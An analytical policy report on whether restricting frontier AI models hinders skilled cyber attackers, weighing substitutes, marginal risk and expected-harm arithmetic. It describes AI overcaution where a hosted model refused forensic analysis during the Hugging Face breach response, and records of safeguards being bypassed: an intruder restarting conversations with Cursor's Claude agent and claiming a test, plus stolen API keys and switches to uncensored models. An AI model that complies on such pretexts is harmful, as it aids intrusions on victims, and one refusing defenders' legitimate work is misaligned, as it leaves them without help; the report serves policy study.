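# Whether restricting frontier AI models hinders skilled cyber attackers

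## Attackers, restrictions and what it means to hinder

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and outsiders can usually use it only through its developer's service. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI limit how much their models help with hacking. They train the models to refuse some requests, and they also filter requests, close accounts, vet customers and occasionally withhold a model altogether. Critics reply that skilled attackers lose little, since they already have tools and expertise and can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The dispute is hard to settle in general terms because "attacker", "restriction" and "hinder" can each mean very different things.

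A case from the spring of 2026 shows how one experienced intruder dealt with refusals. A new ransomware gang called Aur0ra (ransomware gangs lock or steal data and demand payment) used the AI coding assistant Cursor to help break in to at least seven companies. On a server the gang had left open to the internet, the startup Gambit Security found 28 chat sessions with Cursor's agent, a program that can run commands as well as give advice. Raphael Satter of Reuters reviewed part of the logs. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused a handful of requests, but the hacker nearly always got past a refusal by restarting the conversation and insisting that the hack was part of a test. One log of the agent's reasoning contains the line "This is a test environment, so it is legal."

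This was not the work of beginners. The security company CloudSEK traced an operator of the same gang who also used Cursor and had compromised more than twenty organisations in nine countries. The operator had attack code ready for at least a dozen software flaws, most of it copied unchanged from public sources.

A skilled attacker whose request is refused can do more than reword it. One option is to use a different account, possibly a stolen one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. Another option is to switch to a rival service. According to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools*, the people who breached several Mexican government agencies turned to ChatGPT when Claude stopped answering certain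 requests. Attackers can also use a model that doesn't refuse, usually an open-weight model that someone has retrained. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study of chat logs that hackers left behind, describes an actor who abandoned a refusing model for an uncensored version, which completed the task. Finally, attackers can always do the work by hand.

Each of these is a substitute, meaning a tool, person or other model that an attacker can use in place of the restricted one. A model's uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with it than without it, and its marginal uplift is how much more the same attacker achieves with it than with the best available substitute. The critics' case is about marginal uplift. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports, from the same Cisco research, that hackers of all skill levels still work mostly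 with closed models, which the critics need to explain.

### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a sequence of steps called the attack chain. Most security people use the ATT&CK catalogue, in which the American non-profit MITRE lists fourteen kinds of step. Five stages are enough to follow the argument.

The first stage is reconnaissance, when the attacker gathers information about the target, such as which servers face the internet and what software they run. Initial access means getting into the network through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. Privilege escalation means gaining what the security company Palo Alto Networks calls "higher-level permissions", typically those of an administrator. Lateral movement means moving from one machine to others inside the network. The last stage is theft or damage, when the attacker copies data out or encrypts it.

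Anthropic describes a real attack in which a group it links to Russian espionage stole credentials for the remote-access gateway used by staff at a North African government technology authority. The group used them to take over the central account server, then copied more than 300,000 national identity records from there. Exploiting a flaw to get in would have added work at the start of the attack and changed little afterwards.

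Attackers who use a software flaw need an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns the flaw into unauthorised access or control. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. An N-day is a flaw that has been disclosed but not yet patched everywhere, so an attacker has to use it before the target is updated. Finding a zero-day takes research, but an attacker using an N-day may only need to download exploit code, as the Aur0ra operator's collection of public code suggests.

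Attackers can use AI at any of these points in the chain. They can link several points with an agent framework, which is software that lets a model run tools, keep records and carry out many steps without a person. Anthropic found attackers using frameworks that anyone can download, such as PentAGI, and these remain available even when a model is restricted.

### Attackers from OC1 to OC5

The usual scale for attackers comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues on how attackers might steal AI models. It defines five levels of "operational capacity", and each includes the abilities of those below it. Nevo and colleagues also asked experts how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with a given technique against an average technology company with ordinary defences. The last two columns give those estimates for N-days and zero-days.

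| Level | Comparable to | Budget | Typical cases | Success with a patched flaw | Success finding and using a zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random | 40–60% | Up to 20% |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 60–80% | 20–40% |
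| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Over 80% | Over 80% |

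In this report, a skilled attacker is a person or group able to carry out a full intrusion without AI, which covers OC2 to OC5. The range starts at OC2 because a capable professional with a few weeks to spend can usually complete an intrusion using known flaws and deception. RAND's experts gave an OC2 operation a 60–80% chance of succeeding with social engineering (tricking people) and a 40–60% chance of widening its access once inside. They put the chance of widening access at 20–40% for OC1. A novice, who could not carry out a full intrusion without help, belongs at OC1.

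The levels are an imperfect fit because they describe operations, not people. An experienced hacker who sprays attacks at random counts as OC1 for that operation. Insiders count as OC3 because of their access, whatever their technical ability, and they are not the skilled attackers at issue here. Attackers at a low level can still do harm. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting AI companies' know-how, kept the same five definitions and reported that experts considered several ways in, including exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, feasible even for OC1.

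"Skilled" therefore covers a very wide range. The zero-day column shows that an OC2 operation will probably fail to find and use a zero-day, whereas an OC3 operation will probably succeed. A steady supply is harder to get, and RAND's experts put the chance of access to zero-days at scale at 20–40% for OC3 and 60–80% for OC4. A model that is good at finding flaws would give a lone professional something they mostly lack, while a state service would get more of what it already has. RAND's figures are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. The figures date from 2024, when AI agents did not yet do much of an intruder's work, which makes them useful here as an approximate baseline without AI.

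That baseline is getting harder to observe. Anthropic argues that the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who is behind it. The hacktivist with the stolen keys, apparently one person, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Whether someone like that is skilled depends on what they could have done without the model, which can't be determined from the attack alone.

### What restrictions act on

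A restriction is any measure that limits the help a model gives with hacking. Restrictions differ mainly in what they act on, which largely determines how an attacker gets round them.

Refusals and filters act on the answer. Refusals come from the model's training, while filters check the request or the reply separately. Some developers also add probes, which are detectors that read the model's internal activity. In Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an Anthropic representative commenting on the Mexican breach mentioned such probes in Claude Opus 4.6. All of these safeguards rely on the conversation, which does not establish who is typing. A criminal who plausibly claims to be running an authorised test can therefore get help that an honest defender does not. When the AI company Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, the hosted model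 it relied on refused to analyse forensic data, and Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that this delayed the response.

Monitoring and bans apply to whole accounts. Unlike refusals, they let the developer review weeks of activity together, including requests that seem harmless on their own. Anthropic banned accounts belonging to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. But a ban only affects accounts the developer has linked to the attacker. The same affiliates stole API keys from companies they broke into and used one of the keys to run attacks for about three weeks, so the activity appeared to come from the key's rightful owner.

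In vetting, the developer checks who a customer is and what the work is for before allowing fuller help with hacking, for example to a firm that tests its clients' defences. A refusal involves no identity check. Vetting also gives attackers a reason to target approved customers. Anthropic saw groups trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes.

The bluntest restriction is to withhold a model from general release, which a developer may do by choice, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models, or on a government's orders. Attackers without access to the model can't get around this by rewording their prompts, so they have to steal the model or use a substitute. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to get a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen approaches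 and all of them failed, though it is reporting on its own defences.

With an open-weight model, the developer loses nearly all of this. The model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away, and the developer has no account to ban. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that publishing a model's weights also limits the ability to monitor misuse. How long a restriction on a frontier model can matter therefore depends partly on the open-weight lag, the time until somebody releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

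### Four senses of "hinder"

A restriction can hinder an attack by preventing it, slowing it, making it more expensive or making it easier to detect. The last three effects can matter a good deal even when the attack succeeds. Critics who point out that a determined intruder got in anyway are using "hinder" to mean "prevent".

A simple model of risk shows why. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build the yearly damage from a type of attack out of four factors. Reduced to averages, the relation is

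expected yearly harm = N × A × p × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the damage when it does. Prevention lowers p. Delay lowers A, because the same crew gets through fewer targets. Higher costs lower A as well, and they lower N if some attackers decide that the work no longer pays. Detection can act on several factors: a defender who notices an intruder early may stop the attack or limit the damage, and an arrest takes an attacker out of the count. When Murray and colleagues estimated how AI changes these factors in nine attack scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk. They advise against relying on their exact figures, some of which come from language models standing in for experts, but the result is a reason not to look at p alone.

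In the Aur0ra case, Gambit's director of threat intelligence guessed that Cursor's agent made the hackers 30 to 50% faster. If that refers to their rate of work, a crew that completes 100 attacks with the agent would complete between 67 and 77 in the same time without it. That is a substantial hindrance, even if every individual break-in remains possible. Had the agent refused every request, it would have slowed the crew by at most this much, since they would have looked for a substitute. The guess is also uncertain, because Reuters could not establish how far the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

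Delaying an attack sometimes prevents it. An attacker exploiting an N-day vulnerability has to act before the target installs the patch, so losing a few days can mean losing the chance. The same delay may make no difference to an attacker with a stolen password if nobody has noticed the theft.

Cost is harder to judge from outside, particularly for states. State services build exploits in advance and use them repeatedly, so one more attack costs them far less than the exploit's market price, which RAND illustrates with a $500,000 flaw in the Chrome browser. A restriction doesn't affect exploits they already have, but it can raise the cost of replacing them once defenders patch the flaws.

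In the Mexican breach, the restriction failed in the first sense but had some effect in the other three. The intruder got in, and ThaiCERT puts the number of exposed personal records at about 195 million. Claude refused some requests even after the campaign was under way, and the intruder had to spend time finding wording that worked, though the delay may have amounted to only hours. Using a second service for the steps Claude would not help with took extra effort. Anthropic eventually banned the intruder's accounts, although this did not recover the data. Each refused and reworded request also added to a record that Anthropic could examine once Gambit reported the campaign.

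These effects can also work against each other. A ban that leads an attacker to switch to an open-weight model on a private machine may well slow the attack and make it more expensive, but the developer can no longer observe it.

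## The argument that restrictions add little, premise by premise

Many of the people who say that restrictions add little work in computer security, and they accept that AI is useful to attackers. Their complaint is that a restriction changes too little of what attackers can do. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy … makes us way less safe*, makes the case most fully. In its strongest form, with some additions from other critics, the argument runs:

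1. Skilled attackers can already break in to almost any organisation without AI.
2. Attackers who want AI have close substitutes for a restricted model, chiefly open-weight models.
3. Determined attackers get the restricted models anyway.
4. Restrictions deprive defenders of tools they need.

Restricting a frontier model therefore achieves little, and it does net harm if defenders lose more than attackers do.

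Any one of the first three premises would be enough to show that a restriction achieves little. If AI adds almost nothing to a skilled attacker's results, withholding it changes almost nothing, however poor the substitutes are. If a substitute is nearly as good as the restricted model, withholding that model changes little, however much AI adds. And if attackers get the restricted model anyway, the restriction has little effect on them, however useful the model is and however poor the substitutes are. Anyone defending restrictions has to rebut all three premises, at least for some attackers, and then show that the benefit exceeds the burden on defenders.

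Saxe supports some restrictions. He wants closed frontier models to offer their full cybersecurity abilities widely, "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response". Monitoring and account bans are restrictions, so he is objecting to refusals, vetted access and withheld models. He would also like American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help attackers, but thinks it more dangerous for servers across democratic countries to run models that the Chinese government indirectly controls.

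### What would refute each premise

Saxe supports the claim that skilled attackers can already break in by pointing to penetration tests, in which an organisation pays a team to attack its own network. He says anyone who has ordered one knows that a skilled, well-funded team gets in with traditional techniques. He also argues that AI has been able to help deceive people for a few years, yet attackers have not transformed their operations. *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* adds that intruders who accomplish anything will occasionally give themselves away, so a large rise in attacks would be visible.

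The missing surge is ambiguous evidence, because developers were restricting frontier models during those years and the restrictions may have prevented one. It is stronger evidence that open-weight models gave attackers little help, since attackers could use those models freely and there was still no surge. The penetration tests are better evidence, but each covers only one target, and a team that can break into any target may still lack the time to break into all of them.

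Saxe's premise would therefore be weaker if a skilled team completed intrusions with a frontier model but failed at them without it, or if a team succeeded about as often either way but got through many more targets with the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *The AI Security Landscape* that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents for everything from reconnaissance to copying out data. Such groups evidently find agents worth using, but this doesn't show how much they gain from them.

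Saxe puts open-weight substitutes only a few months behind closed models. He adds that an attacker can remove an open-weight model's safety training and then train it further for offence, which could make it more useful than a closed model. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that such retraining takes far fewer resources than building the model did. ChinaTalk's interview with Saxe, *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, discusses the possibility of states turning Chinese open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi into weapons this way. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model.

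R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster Not New* cites a test by the security company Aisle, which gave cheap open-weight models code in which Anthropic's Mythos had found flaws. All eight models, including a very small one with 3.6 billion active parameters, detected a well-known flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code. An attacker starting with a whole operating system would have to find that code first, and the test did not measure how well the small models could do that.

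Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that far fewer people can afford to run a leading model than can download one. An open-weight model as capable as Mythos would give a state service or a rich criminal group a close substitute for Mythos, but it might be no substitute for someone with a laptop. This supports the critics' argument about skilled attackers, who are the most likely to have the hardware.

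The claim about substitutes would be false if the same operators did much worse with the best open-weight model than with the frontier model. Attackers' choices are also evidence. The criminal who attacked AI companies to get a pre-release Claude model presumably did not think the free models were as good.

Critics of restrictions disagree about whether attackers get restricted models anyway. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", because safeguards can't tell a criminal from an authorised tester by the request alone. Saxe expects that attackers will not rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams would monitor and block them. If Saxe is right about a given group, bans do keep it from using frontier models, and the case against restrictions depends on how good the substitutes are. Substitutes don't matter for a group that can get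 the restricted models anyway, as Uren expects.

Uren's reason is also much stronger against refusals than against vetting or withholding, which do not depend on judging intent from a conversation. Evidence against the claim for those measures would be skilled attackers who tried to get a restricted model and failed, or who got it only late or briefly. The failed attacks on AI companies are an example, though a single criminal's failure is weak evidence of how a state service would fare.

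The last premise is that equal access would favour defenders. Saxe argues that they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack, which lets them check it before release. In CEPA's *Cybersecurity: Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands*, the consultant Brian Williamson writes that restrictions may at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders behind. He cites the Hugging Face breach, in which the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after the refusal.

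That example also counts against the critics, because GLM-5.2 completed the task, and the better the open-weight substitutes are, the less a defender loses when a frontier model refuses. Critics can still argue that refusals burden defenders more than criminals, because criminals lie to get past them and honest defenders mostly don't, or because a company may be unwilling to run a Chinese model. The premise would be weaker if records showed that vetted defenders get the help they need quickly, or if trials showed that defenders do equally well with a substitute.

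Some critics object to restrictions because of their wider effects. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the American ban on foreign use of Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, showed other countries that Washington can cut off their access, and that some may choose Chinese AI instead. This argument concerns trade and political power, so measurements of hacking would not settle it.

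Several of these critics concede that restrictions cause a delay. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*, call access controls a temporary solution because other developers soon catch up. They want the government to invest in defence. A temporary restriction can still be worth having. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much the delay is worth.

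### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The critics' comparison between a restricted model and its substitutes comes from an earlier argument about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined the marginal risk of such models as how much they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, credits some of the same people with inviting practitioners, in a policy brief, to think about marginal risk.

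Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add. An analyst describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then establishes how much risk and how much defence exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond to the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They said this did not make the studies wrong. A study's failure to show marginal risk also does not establish that the risk is small.

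Kapoor and colleagues also assessed one kind of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They also doubted that the developers of closed models could reliably spot misuse, since searching for flaws is often legitimate. In February 2024 they concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That conclusion is a poor guide to the models of 2026, although the method still applies.

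Kapoor and colleagues asked whether releasing open models is dangerous when closed ones exist, while critics of restrictions ask whether restricting closed models is useful when open ones exist. Each question is reasonable for a single decision, but together they let companies use each kind of model to justify loosening controls on the other. A company about to publish a model's weights can say that attackers already get what they want from closed models, and a company about to relax its safeguards can say that attackers already have open weights. Each may be right at the time, but every such step makes more help available to attackers.

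*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem in general terms. A developer can compare a new model with a world that has no modern AI, or with one that already contains the most dangerous models available. With the second baseline, every new model may look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. As an invented example, suppose each release raises expected harm by 8% over the previous best model. Each would pass a test that allows 10%, but ten releases would more than double the harm.

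Developers have already written such comparisons into their policies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers widely use marginal risk but measure it against inconsistent baselines. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes provisions that let a company lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve companies' safety policies and warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

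The best available substitute is still the right comparison for judging the effect of one restriction, and that substitute depends on how many models the restriction covers. When Claude refused, the intruder in the Mexican breach turned to ChatGPT, another frontier service. If every closed service had refused, the intruder would have been left with an open-weight model. A finding that one company's safeguards achieve little therefore doesn't show that safeguards shared across companies would achieve little. Judging whether the world is becoming more dangerous also requires a comparison with having no AI.

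### The argument as arithmetic

The earlier formula for expected harm (actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success) can express all four premises. Let B be the formula's result when a group of attackers has no AI, S the result when it has the best substitute, and F the result when it has the frontier model. The group's total uplift is F − B. A restriction that works perfectly leaves the group with the substitute, so the harm it averts is F − S.

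Restrictions don't work perfectly. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of a model. Call this q. The averted harm then becomes (1 − q) × (F − S), on the simplifying assumption that attackers who get through lose nothing on the way. Subtracting C, the extra harm that occurs because defenders have lost help, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = (1 − q) × (F − S) − C

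If skilled attackers can already do everything, F is close to B, and F − S is small because S lies between B and F. If substitutes are good, S is close to F. If attackers get restricted models anyway, q is close to 1. C is the burden on defenders, and the restriction does net harm when C exceeds the harm it averts.

The following example uses invented figures to compare a small group of skilled attackers, who hit valuable targets, with a large group of novices, who mostly fail and do little damage when they succeed.

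| Group and model | Actors | Attempts per actor | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, no AI | 100 | 10 | 0.30 | $2m | $600m |
| Skilled, substitute | 100 | 13 | 0.32 | $2m | $832m |
| Skilled, frontier model | 100 | 15 | 0.33 | $2m | $990m |
| Novices, no AI | 10,000 | 2 | 0.005 | $0.1m | $10m |
| Novices, substitute | 11,000 | 2 | 0.01 | $0.1m | $22m |
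| Novices, frontier model | 15,000 | 2 | 0.02 | $0.1m | $60m |

The restriction prevents about four times as much harm in dollars from the skilled group as from novices, even though percentages make it look mainly useful against novices. The frontier model multiplies the harm that novices do by six, while it increases the skilled group's harm by only 65%. The restriction removes $38m of the novices' $50m uplift, or 76%, and $158m of the skilled group's $390m, or 41%. The dollar reduction is larger for the skilled group because its uplift is much larger.

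The group with the larger relative uplift can thus have the smaller absolute uplift, and the comparison also depends on what one counts. The restriction prevents 380 successful attacks by novices and 79 by skilled attackers. A government worried about the number of victims and an insurer worried about the size of claims could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same table.

Critics are nearly right about break-ins in this example, because the frontier model raises skilled attackers' chance of success only from 30% without AI to 33%. Most of the benefit of restricting the model comes from slowing attackers down. If the restriction reduced their attempts from 15 to 13 but left their chance of success at 33%, it would still avert $132m of the $158m. Showing that skilled attackers can already break in therefore does not show that they gain little from the model.

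Small changes to the other figures would strengthen the critics' argument considerably. If a better open-weight model allowed skilled attackers 14.5 attempts each with a 33% chance of success, restricting the frontier model would avert only $33m of the harm they cause. If half of them got the frontier model despite the restriction, the averted harm would fall from the original $158m to $79m. The example also holds defences constant. If the restriction weakened defenders enough that skilled attackers using the substitute succeeded 38% of the time instead of 32%, it would no longer reduce the harm from that group.

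### The SaferAI risk models

Murray and colleagues, nearly half of whom worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, have tried to estimate such numbers for real attacks. They chose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. In one, OC1 amateurs use phishing to redirect invoice payments. In the other eight, attackers at OC2 or above steal data with purchased passwords, steal passwords to sell, flood a company's servers with traffic, use ransomware against small or large companies, sabotage small or large infrastructure operators, or, at OC5, spy on a weapons manufacturer.

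Each scenario has a list of ATT&CK steps that the attacker must complete. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before. In the baseline for ransomware against a small company, the chances include 60% for initial access, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for privilege escalation, 65% for lateral movement, 80% for deploying the ransomware and about 30% for getting paid. Their product is about 3%. If AI raised the chance of initial access to 80% and changed nothing else, the attack's overall chance of success would rise by a third.

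In the baseline, attackers make no significant use of AI. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: Cybench, which contains competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They asked experts what value each factor in the formula would take if attackers had an AI able to solve a particular problem from one of these sets.

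Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario in a Delphi study. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

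A Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' answers. It repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values. The result was a spread of possible yearly losses for each scenario, which preserved the experts' uncertainty.

With the AI of autumn 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The amateur phishing scenario had the largest relative increase, but Murray and colleagues otherwise found no uniform pattern that favoured low-level or high-level attackers. These results count against a general claim that AI helps only novices. They don't show which group adds more harm in dollars, for the reason the invented example illustrates.

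Risk appeared to fall in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and OC5 espionage, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to cause friction and sometimes mislead their users. Slightly lower values for several factors produce a much lower result when multiplied together.

The rest of the fall is an artefact of how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Some baseline estimates included very high values that were unlikely but possible, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the simulation calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For example, invented values of 0, 10 and 100 give an average of about 23, while 5, 10 and 15 give an average of 10. The average falls by more than half even though the most likely value is the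 same. The apparent fall is therefore weak evidence that AI fails to help the most capable states.

Murray and colleagues warn against relying on the exact figures, and the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated shows why. The humans expected much larger increases in risk, in places more than ten times larger, so the estimates for the eight scenarios with only simulated experts may understate the uplift. AI has also improved since these estimates were made. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability months later, in April 2026. Murray and colleagues estimated considerably higher risk from an AI that could solve every problem in both benchmarks.

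The choice of baseline is a bigger limitation for the argument over restrictions. The models compare attackers without AI to attackers who are assumed to have full use of it (F − B), either through a closed model with its safeguards defeated or through a modified open-weight one. This comparison is relevant to whether AI adds much to what skilled attackers can already do, but Murray and colleagues did not estimate how much of the increase would remain if those attackers had to use a substitute.

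The SaferAI estimates also conflict with the invented example, in which skilled attackers gain mostly by making more attempts. Attempts per actor were never the largest contributor to the change in risk in those estimates. The simulated experts thought the danger of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure would limit attempts. The guess that Cursor's agent made the Aur0ra hackers 30 to 50% faster is some evidence for the example, but it concerns one gang, and faster work need not lead to proportionally more attacks.

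The human experts disagreed about the same issue when discussing ransomware. Some expected a large gain, because finding flaws and writing exploits take up most of a crew's time and a capable AI could do much of that work. Others replied that established crews already have the skills, and that the hardest part of entering the business is not technical. LockBit, which rents ransomware to other criminals, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. A crew that could attack more often might also decide not to, since more attacks attract more attention, and the experts found that choice hard to quantify.

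## What skilled attackers can do without a restricted model

Experienced intruders rarely carry out every part of an attack themselves. They download, buy or reuse what they need, and did so long before language models could write code. The claim that skilled attackers can already break in depends largely on these resources, which cover some steps of an intrusion much better than others.

### What attackers can download, buy or hire

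| Resource | What the attacker gets | Work it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Public exploit databases, such as Exploit-DB | Code that exploits disclosed flaws | Writing an exploit for an N-day |
| Metasploit, a free toolkit for penetration testers | Exploits packaged with the programs to run once they succeed | Making separate pieces of code work together |
| Cobalt Strike, a commercial toolkit that criminals pirate | Remote control of machines already compromised | Building software to operate inside a network |
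| Stolen credentials | Working passwords, sometimes with login cookies | Initial access |
| Access brokers | A tested way in to a particular organisation | Finding a victim and getting in |
| Exploit brokers | A zero-day and the code to use it | Months of research |
| Hired specialists | Malware, ransom negotiation, money laundering | Learning another trade |

Stolen credentials often come from infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer. Access brokers package and sell them. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) explains that ransomware crews can then buy access and concentrate on spreading through the network and extorting the victim. For half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, the leak came within 95 days of the attack. The timing suggests a link, though the attackers may have got in another way.

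Much of this costs an attacker little or nothing, but zero-days are expensive. The Chrome flaw that RAND priced at $500,000 would cost fifty times the budget of an OC2 operation and half the budget of an OC3 one. A broker may also refuse to sell to a criminal. Independent attackers therefore rely mostly on disclosed flaws and stolen passwords, which work only against organisations that have left a flaw unpatched or a password usable.

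### How breaches begin

Many organisations leave attackers both exploitable software flaws and credentials they can steal. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of the breaches it covers, from November 2024 to October 2025, began with an exploited software flaw. The share was 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's reports. Credential abuse was the first step in only 13% of breaches, although Passwork, which sells password software, notes that it occurred at some stage in 39%.

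The security company Rapid7 (2026) found a different order of entry routes in the incidents it handled in 2025. In 43.9% of them, the attacker used a valid account without multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough to get in. Rapid7 counted its own cases, whereas Verizon pools data from police forces, insurers and many security firms, so their rankings can differ. Skilled attackers could use either route before AI.

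Attackers are also using newly disclosed flaws sooner. Rapid7 measured the time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. These figures only approximate the time to exploitation, because CISA lists a flaw after it has evidence of an attack, and the first attack usually comes earlier. They also exclude flaws that nobody exploits.

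Defenders move more slowly. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, Help Net Security reports, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. An attacker who takes two weeks to write an exploit by hand will therefore often find the target still unpatched. Saving those two weeks matters mainly against organisations that patch within days, or when rival attackers are after the same victims.

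It is unclear how much AI contributed to these trends. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But the data predates the strongest current models, and Verizon attributes the slower patching to the growing number of flaws that organisations have to fix. The breach figures are therefore decent evidence that attackers did well with weaker AI or none.

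Breach statistics are weaker evidence that a skilled attacker can get in anywhere, because they count only victims, and an organisation with current patches and multi-factor authentication is less likely to be among them. A criminal who will take any victim can choose easy targets, but a spy who needs a particular ministry's files can't, and may find that no broker is selling access to that ministry.

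### Which steps AI makes cheaper

The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) was already assessing AI's effect by attack phase and type of attacker when models were much weaker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, added the cost of each phase. It argued that the main danger of frontier AI in hacking is a sharp drop in the cost of steps that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare expertise; making an already cheap step cheaper changes little.

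Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the expensive phases in thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the Equifax data breach. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Each expert first assessed two attacks, and a second expert then reviewed or commented on the estimates. The researchers converted the labour to dollars at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

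| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation (preparing the exploit, malware or lure) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
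| Actions on objectives (theft or damage) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

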